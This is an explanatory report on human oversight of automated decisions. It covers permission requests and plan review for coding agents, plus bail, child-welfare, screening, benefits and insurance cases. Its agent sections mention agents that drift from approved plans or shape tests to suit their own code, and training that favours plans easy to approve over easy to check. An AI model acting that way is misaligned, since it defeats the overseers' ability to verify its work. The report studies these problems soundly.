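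The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though the testers who saw that many requests may have differed from the rest, for instance by approving things faster. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions or more breaks would solve only a small part of the problem.

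Some of these failures may have come from the setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the disk, and they may have assumed that the test environment was safe to damage. A developer whose own files were at risk might look more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, and real developers also have deadlines, which may make them less careful.

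The experiment measured only the catch rate. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so a fair comparison also needs the false override rate, which Anthropic doesn't report for either the testers or the check. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but outsiders can't tell how many of those blocks were justified. An unnecessary block often does little harm, since the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user.

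### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Many users may be approving by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but the high approval rate alone doesn't prove it, since most commands are harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. An attentive user refuses all ten, along with 290 harmless commands that she would rather handle differently. An inattentive user refuses 300 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the attentive user catches all the dangerous ones, while the inattentive user catches 3% of them on average. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, because the researchers knew which requests the testers should have refused.

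The 97% also leaves out the actions that people never see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. These users had effectively stopped reviewing individual actions before Anthropic changed the default.

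Users treat plans differently from individual commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. One explanation is that a plan is easier to judge. A user may not know exactly which permissions a cloud role grants, but she knows whether she wanted her payment system rewritten. Rejecting a plan also disrupts less work than rejecting a command halfway through a job.

But a plan also covers many actions, so users have more to object to. If users objected to 3% of individual actions, and a plan contained 16 actions with unrelated problems, they would object to something in about 39% of plans even if they were no more attentive. The calculation is artificial, since a plan isn't a list of commands, but it shows that the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure a difference in attention. The 39% also doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because many rejections are probably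 requests for a different approach, which are useful to the user whether or not the original plan was wrong.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

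This comparison is much weaker than the experiment. Users mostly chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, if the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 serious cases. If they flagged 3,000 of 100,000 automated sessions, 2.4% would be 72. The automated mode would then look safer among flagged sessions despite having more serious cases overall. Ruling this out would require the rate of serious harm among all sessions.

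Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since the change lets its agents work for longer without interruption. The experiment is still hard to dismiss, because its design is simple and the gap is very large. A false override rate and a test by someone without a commercial interest would make the case for the automated check much stronger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is sensible if users save their attention for a few such changes, but the testers' results early in their sessions suggest that they can't count on a permission request to make them notice the danger.

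### How developers supervise agents at work

Permission requests are only one part of supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They found oversight at four stages:

- Before the task, developers write instructions, restrict the agent's permissions and list things it must not delete.
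- During planning, they work out an approach with the agent, break the job into small pieces and sometimes write the hardest part themselves.
- While the agent runs, they can watch its actions and interrupt it.
- Afterwards, they read the code, test it and ask for changes.

The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did tended to skim. Developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Interrupting an agent didn't always help. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't correct it, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

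The developers put most of their effort into planning and final review. They planned in detail partly to avoid difficult reviews later, because they found an agent's code harder to understand than their own. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Every correction could also alter other parts of the code, so they had to review it all again.

To cope with this, the developers used shortcuts. They treated a good plan as a sign that the agent had done what it planned, and passing tests as proof that the code worked. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. When the work was unfamiliar, they often had to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

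Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is too much material for anyone to read in full, and they are probably right. But some shortcuts are better than others. A test can reveal a fault the developer would have missed, provided it covers the right behaviour and the agent hasn't shaped it to suit its own code. A convincing plan is no evidence that the agent followed it. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code destined for a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

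Interviews can show what kinds of oversight exist but not how often they work, and people may make their habits sound better than they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants were giving agents fairly small tasks. Watching an agent may matter more when it runs overnight, but it is also much less practical.

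### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that with current agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Applying Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants, they say that supervisors who mostly approve requests lose the attention and skill that the job requires, and that beginners may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also add a mechanism that Bainbridge's account didn't have. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it is short and confident, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training can favour plans that are easy to approve over plans that are easy to check. The next version may then get through review more easily without being any safer. This can happen whenever approval is a poor measure of careful review, even if nobody wants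 careless supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has made any particular agent worse.

The evidence for the rest of the argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about approval fatigue, but a decline over 50 requests isn't deskilling, because a tired tester may recover by the next morning, while someone who hasn't programmed for two years may not. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation, essay writing with chatbots, and developers' own accounts. It makes long-term harm to agent supervisors plausible but doesn't show how large that harm is.

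Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is different from adapting to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The usage data suggest that people are already adapting, but partly by switching off permission requests. This saves their attention and may be wise for harmless commands, but it doesn't make them better supervisors.

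Another objection is that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The case for replacing the person with an automated check is already fairly strong for spotting plainly dangerous commands, but much weaker for deciding whether the agent is doing what the user wanted, because only the user has some of the information needed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limiting what an agent may do alone, so that it asks for a person's attention only when it needs their judgment. Such limits are compatible with removing most permission requests, as long as the important ones remain.

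### Plans and limits as a form of oversight

When an agent runs commands without asking, its user is at most on the loop for those commands, and the developers in the interviews seldom watched. Most of the user's influence comes from the plan she approved and the limits she set beforehand. This can still be meaningful control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account.

A limit on an agent is more reliable when software enforces it than when it is only a written instruction. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If the software enforces that list, it protects those files even when the developer is asleep. But an agent may ignore a written instruction to be careful. Another developer said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent.

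Approving a plan similarly gives control only if the agent follows it. One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere. So someone has to compare the finished work with the plan. Scientists face the same problem when they delegate research. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results are reproducible.

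With an enforced limit and a check at the end, reviewing plans can reasonably count as oversight, and it probably uses people's knowledge better than a stream of permission requests. Plan review is less convincing as oversight of judgment calls. The analysts in the coin-flip trial were free to choose the other option, but they usually accepted the agent's preference. A plan that sets out only the agent's preferred approach, such as measuring crop yield per hectare in the cooperative's analysis, could have the same effect, even if the user reads every word and could easily change it.

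## Field data from courts, welfare offices and hospitals

Courts, welfare offices and hospitals have used algorithms alongside people for years, and their records show how overseers act when decisions affect real defendants, children and patients. Experimenters know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors, but researchers using field data must infer this from later outcomes, which they can often observe after only one of the possible decisions.

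### The missing outcome

Suppose a judge decides which of 100 arrested people to release before trial. She releases 80, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again, so her misconduct rate is 15%. An algorithm would also have released 80 people, 70 of whom she released and ten of whom she detained. Nine of the 70 missed court or were arrested again, but nobody knows what the other ten would have done, because they were in jail. The algorithm's misconduct rate could have been anywhere from 11%, if all ten had behaved, to 24%, if none had. The judge may therefore have done better or worse than the algorithm, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

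Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can't safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that the ten would have behaved like released people with the same risk scores. The judge may have detained them for a good reason that the score leaves out, which would make them riskier. Lenders and welfare offices have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

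*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and other details such as the charges and the defendant's address. The judges released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Overall, they departed from its recommendation in 18% of cases.

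The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges, since the court assigned cases to them more or less at random within each shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released over 95% of them and others only about 70%. The researchers plotted the rate of misconduct among each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone had been released. They repeated this for defendants below a given risk score, using a range of cutoffs. The results showed how the algorithm would probably have performed at different release rates, including on people the judges had detained.

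They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge could look skilful simply because she released few people.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's would have been. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

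These results depend on the random assignment of cases. When the researchers ignored it and assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

This implies that releasing everyone would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the defendants the judges released. Total misconduct would still have been higher, at nearly 15 cases per 100 defendants instead of about 13, because the judges released only 83% of defendants. The same figures imply that the detained defendants would have misbehaved about 9% of the time, less often than the released ones. But that estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points in either direction, so it is safer to conclude that the judges were poor at choosing whom to detain than that they detained the safest people.

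The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent crime, and when they weighted misconduct by its cost to society. Their method depends on extending a line beyond most of the data. Even when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

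All of these judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. Warnings from court staff, for example that a defendant was a threat to others, did predict misconduct, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight.

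The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change. In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones emphasised mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

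These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because the estimates for individual judges are noisy. The researchers classified a judge as "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and all other judges as "high-skill". The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who did worse than the algorithm.

Other evidence suggests that judges are inconsistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and co-authors in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual standards without their day-to-day variation.

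### Randomised trials of a risk score

A court can also show the score to judges in some cases and withhold it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, which made the allocation essentially random.

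The trial measured two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved if released without it. The second is invisible, but randomisation gets around this. Let *B* be the share of all defendants who would behave if released. The share of mistaken decisions in each group is then

(released and misbehaved) + [*B* − (released and behaved)].

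Nobody knows *B*, but because the allocation is random, it should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's mistakes from the other's. They can therefore tell whether the score reduced mistakes without knowing how many mistakes the judges made.

Showing judges the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool, did not noticeably make their decisions more accurate. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they could not see it and about 24% when they could. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to a judge, at least for predicting whether defendants would miss court or commit a violent crime, because the PSA proposed cash bail for too many people who would have done neither.

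The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as the court received them, including the cut-off. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. In that case, judges could improve on its recommendations just by being more lenient, even if they were poor at judging which defendants were riskier.

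Judges in Utah were harsher than the PSA recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases, in which judges decided from paper files without a hearing. The file contained the charges and usually a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. The judge could also search for a criminal record, and in about half the cases saw the PSA. When they saw it, judges still departed from its recommendation in about 52% of cases, mostly by requiring cash bail when it proposed release. But seeing the PSA did raise the share of defendants released without cash bail, from about 18% to 24%.

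Whether this was an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge releases someone, not whether bail would change it. Some people would commit a crime either way, and the Wisconsin measure counts requiring bail from them as correct even though it doesn't prevent the crime. The researchers compared decisions under many assumptions about how harmful bail and crime are. The more harmful they assumed bail to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better. Under some other assumptions, judges did better without it or the data were inconclusive.

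### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can influence a judge even if it tells her nothing new about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Decisions changed even when the predicted risk stayed the same, according to McKay's account of this research in *Who decides?* (2025).

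Albright suggests that the recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. This is almost the reverse of the moral crumple zone, because the overseer uses the machine as protection from blame. A high rate of agreement may therefore reflect self-protection as well as trust in the algorithm.

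Public scrutiny can have a similar effect in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct barely changed. Accountability to the public therefore changed the judges' decisions without noticeably improving them.

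A tool's influence can also fade over time, as Stevenson and Doleac found with a sentencing algorithm in Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite their study as a reason to worry less about automation bias in courts. That seems fair about overreliance, but judges who ignore an algorithm can also make mistakes, as most of those in the mid-Atlantic city did.

### A child-protection score that was wrong

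The most encouraging field evidence for human discretion comes from a technical fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced for its child-abuse hotline in August 2016. When someone reports a concern, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. The tool gives the report a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier child-welfare cases, crime and use of public services. If it predicts a very high risk that a child will end up in care, it flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

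For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros in place of information about a family's history. The county later recalculated the scores, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score a worker saw with the correct one. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately giving workers false information about children in danger.

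Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which cases to send to investigation. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but to only 15% of the other families they investigated in that range.

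The workers did take the tool into account. Of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag, they sent 58% to investigation before the tool was introduced. Afterwards, they sent 71% of qualifying cases.

Workers were less successful with false alarms. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases with a mistaken mandatory flag, compared with 34% of all flagged cases. If we treat the corrected score as the right answer, the catch rate was 43% and the false override rate somewhat under 34%, so workers were only slightly better than chance at telling wrong flags from right ones. However, few cases had a wrong flag, and declining to investigate a high-scoring case isn't necessarily a mistake, since the caller may have described something that the family had already resolved.

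### Limits of the natural test

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up to the 2020 paper, examined the data more carefully. The fault removed parts of a family's history, so it affected families with some kinds of history more than others. Workers might therefore have investigated cases with wrongly low scores more often because those families were in greater danger than even the corrected scores indicated.

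To allow for this, the researchers compared cases with the same correct score, taking into account the type of allegation, the month and the worker. Cases with scores that were too low were still more likely to lead to an investigation, and those investigations were more likely to lead to services. The workers were evidently making good use of other information. But the follow-up also found a hint of automation bias. In 41 cases the system had wrongly shown a mandatory flag. Workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar cases without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance.

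Most of the scores were also only slightly wrong, and only 10% of the cases that should have had a mandatory flag showed a score that was off by more than five points. Even the "correct" score is only a model's output. The study shows that workers resisted a broken version of the tool, but not that they improved on the working one. Outcomes are missing here too, because when the county didn't investigate a family, nobody learned what an investigator would have found.

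Several features of the job probably helped. Workers had heard the call or read the report, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the missing data, but it might equally have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

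### Racial and income gaps

The follow-up compared decisions made before the tool was introduced, decisions workers made using it, and decisions the tool would have made alone if it had selected the same number of cases for investigation. The table gives the share of reports that led to investigation.

| | A Black child involved | No Black child | A child in a poor area | No child in a poor area |
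|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 68% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 58% | 57% |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 65% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points before and after the tool was introduced, but it would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. The gap between poor and other areas would have been 11 points instead of one. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the scores more readily for one group than another. The gaps were smaller because workers considered things other than the score.

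A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer or more accurate, because if children in one group really were in greater danger, equal rates of investigation would leave more of them unprotected. But the tool learns from public records, which contain more about families who depend on public services, and that is a good reason to worry about its larger gaps.

Human discretion doesn't always narrow such gaps. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where racial gaps grew after a risk score was introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the score's recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally than the algorithm would have. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended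 to be fairer, so there was no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness in that court.

### Mammograms read by one person or two

Hospitals can often find out later whether a decision was right, even a decision to do nothing. If radiologists miss a breast cancer, it may cause symptoms before the next screening appointment. Doctors call this an interval cancer, and counting these cancers reveals some of the mistakes made in screening.

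The Swedish MASAI trial used this measure to test AI in breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial's other group, AI sorted the scans so that one radiologist read some and two read the rest, which is close to deferral except that a person still looked at every scan. Sánchez summarises the results for almost 106,000 women:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
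|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Using one reader per scan instead of two would have halved it, so roughly one scan in nine must still have had two readers. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support didn't make them much more common, and the results showed this.

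The increase in cancers found is harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The rest may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding those earlier could save lives. But some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosed cancers also raise the sensitivity figure, because they count as successes. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The selective labels problem applies here too, because doctors treat the cancers they find and so can't see which ones would have been harmless.

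MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can replace much of its second reading with AI without missing more cancers. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because it didn't record how often radiologists corrected the AI, and no group had its scans read by AI alone. In the small laboratory study of breast screening, readers detected far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. The same may have happened in Sweden without showing up in the totals, if the AI helped readers find more cancers than it led them to overlook.

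### Colonoscopy after doctors got used to AI

Doctors who rely on an AI may get worse at the task themselves, even if the AI improves results while it is in use, much as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the same concern about lawyers who only review AI-drafted contracts. There is little field evidence of deskilling, however.

The best-known example is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. According to Sánchez, the rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards. If the patients were comparable, doctors working without AI found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100 than before.

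The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed between the periods could have affected the result. For example, if staff began to use AI mainly for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. The rate could also have fallen because of heavier workloads or a change in who performed the examinations. Sánchez classes the finding as a "signal", a term for a result from a single study or a design open to such confounding, and concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

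Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may still have the skill. Someone used to an alert may look less carefully when there isn't one, then start looking carefully again after a few weeks without it. A better study would introduce AI at randomly chosen hospitals, have every doctor perform some examinations without it, and continue long enough to see whether any decline grew or disappeared.

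The decline also has to be weighed against the benefits of AI. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A patient might therefore be better off with a somewhat deskilled doctor who has AI than with a doctor who has never used it. Deskilling is more dangerous when the system breaks down or misses an adenoma that only a doctor's own careful search would find.

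### Where discretion helped

The overseers in these studies worked under very different conditions:

| Setting | Information beyond the tool's | Time | Outcomes that come to light | Effect of human discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Extra details in a written report | Hearings usually under five minutes, with the decision generally made beforehand | Misconduct by released defendants only | Worse than the algorithm for about 90% of judges |
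| Bail, Dane County | Other information at a court hearing | Not reported | Misconduct by defendants released without cash bail | More accurate than the PSA's recommendations |
| Child-protection hotline | The caller's account and full county records | Enough to inspect the records | Findings about investigated families only | Resisted many scores that were too low |
| Breast screening | None that the trial measured | Not reported | Cancers found, and later most interval cancers | Not measured separately from the AI |

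Relevant information from outside the tool seems to matter most. The call workers could hear about a child's injuries or see a family history that the tool had lost. The bail judges also had extra information, but much of it was of little use, and most judges weighed it wrongly. Merely adding details to an overseer's screen could therefore make her decisions worse.

Time probably matters as well, though it can't explain why some judges did better than others in the same court. Feedback might help explain that difference. A judge may hear about a defendant who committed a crime after she released him, but she never learns which of the defendants she detained would have caused no trouble. She therefore learns to fear releasing the wrong person more than detaining someone needlessly, which may help explain why the weaker judges became stricter after an unrelated violent crime.

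The comparison between settings is rough because the benchmarks differ. The Allegheny call workers look good partly because researchers compared them with a faulty tool, while the mid-Atlantic judges were compared with a working one. If researchers had compared the call workers with the repaired tool at the same rate of investigation, they might have done no better than the judges.

Such a comparison needs the missing outcomes, which some organisations could obtain. A bank could lend small sums to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repaid. It would learn how often its model and its loan officer were wrong about the people they turned away. A child-protection agency could investigate a random sample of the reports it would normally close, although each unnecessary investigation would put a family through an ordeal. But a court can't release people it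 believes to be dangerous just to find out whether it was right, so it will have to keep relying on the differences between its judges.

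## Case reports of failures with a person in the loop

After a disaster, investigators often reconstruct details that bail statistics lack, such as what the overseer saw, how long she had to act and what she could have done. An inquiry can therefore identify which condition of effective oversight was missing: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, self-control, or the intention to do what the role is for. Inquiries can't establish how often oversight fails, because they are opened in response to harm, not when a caseworker notices the computer's error and pays the claimant.

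### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles up later, so an honest family can end up owing money. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began scoring applications with a "risk classification model". According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it built the model by comparing past applications classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. Not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

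That Dutch civil servant was the overseer. She could examine the application and label the parent a fraudster, but she didn't know why the score was high, so she couldn't check whether the suspicion was justified. DWP doesn't tell its caseworkers why a case received its score either, but it also hides the score, so the file doesn't present the claimant as a suspect.

Her review also came too late to prevent the first harm, because payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. After that, harsh rules left little room for her judgment. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid over a missing signature or a late parental contribution. It automatically gave a second label, for deliberate intent or gross negligence, to parents it had labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000. Nobody verified this second label, which barred them from repaying in instalments.

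The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, so it had a reason to want accusations to stand whether or not they were correct. The reviewers lacked knowledge and much of the power to be lenient, and their employer probably did not want them to find its mistakes.

Explaining the scores to the reviewers might not have been enough, because people who share a model's bias are unlikely to correct it. In a separate search that staff ran themselves, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

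Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered, some losing their homes, and the government resigned in January 2021. Amnesty International calls the model a small part of the scandal, since harsh laws and officials who ignored warnings did much of the damage. According to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the benefits office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle a growing backlog of objections and complaints. Managers shut it down for good in July 2020 because it didn't comply with the GDPR. Neither decision was made because an overseer objected to the model.

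### Claims denied in batches at Cigna

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, uses a system called PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis") that checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those accepted for the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a company doctor to sign.

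ProPublica, which investigated the system with The Capitol Forum, reported that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal records from 2022 showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed, or about five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim.

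Cigna's doctors had the authority to decide claims but knew nothing about the patients. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims didn't even include the patient's gender. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, which gave them little reason to slow down.

More time might not have been enough either. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor, who had his records, wrongly upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

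Real review would also have removed much of the system's commercial advantage. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it estimated that adding a nerve test to the PXDX list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is probably less than a proper review would have cost. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if a company employed enough people to review a machine's decisions faithfully, it wouldn't need the machine. This describes PXDX well, but it is too strong as a general claim, since a machine can pick out the few cases that need attention.

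Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. It declined to answer more detailed questions. Two members later sued in California, and The Hospitalist reports that Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

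It is not known how many of the refusals were wrong. The former executive who developed PXDX said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and he may be correct about most of them. Appeals are little help in judging this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a letter covered by ProPublica, a member of Congress pointed to an 80% reversal rate for another kind of Cigna refusal, but people who contest a refusal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. A signature after 1.2 seconds is nominal oversight even if the list is nearly always right, though the amount of harm it does depends on how accurate the list is.

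### The test car in Tempe

A safety driver in a self-driving car has hours to watch and, on most trips, almost nothing to do. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The operator behind the wheel was on the loop, with the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. She could do so at any moment by braking or steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds:

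| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 2.6 | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and holds back its brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
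| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had a clear view of the road and the power to stop the car, so the missing condition was self-control.

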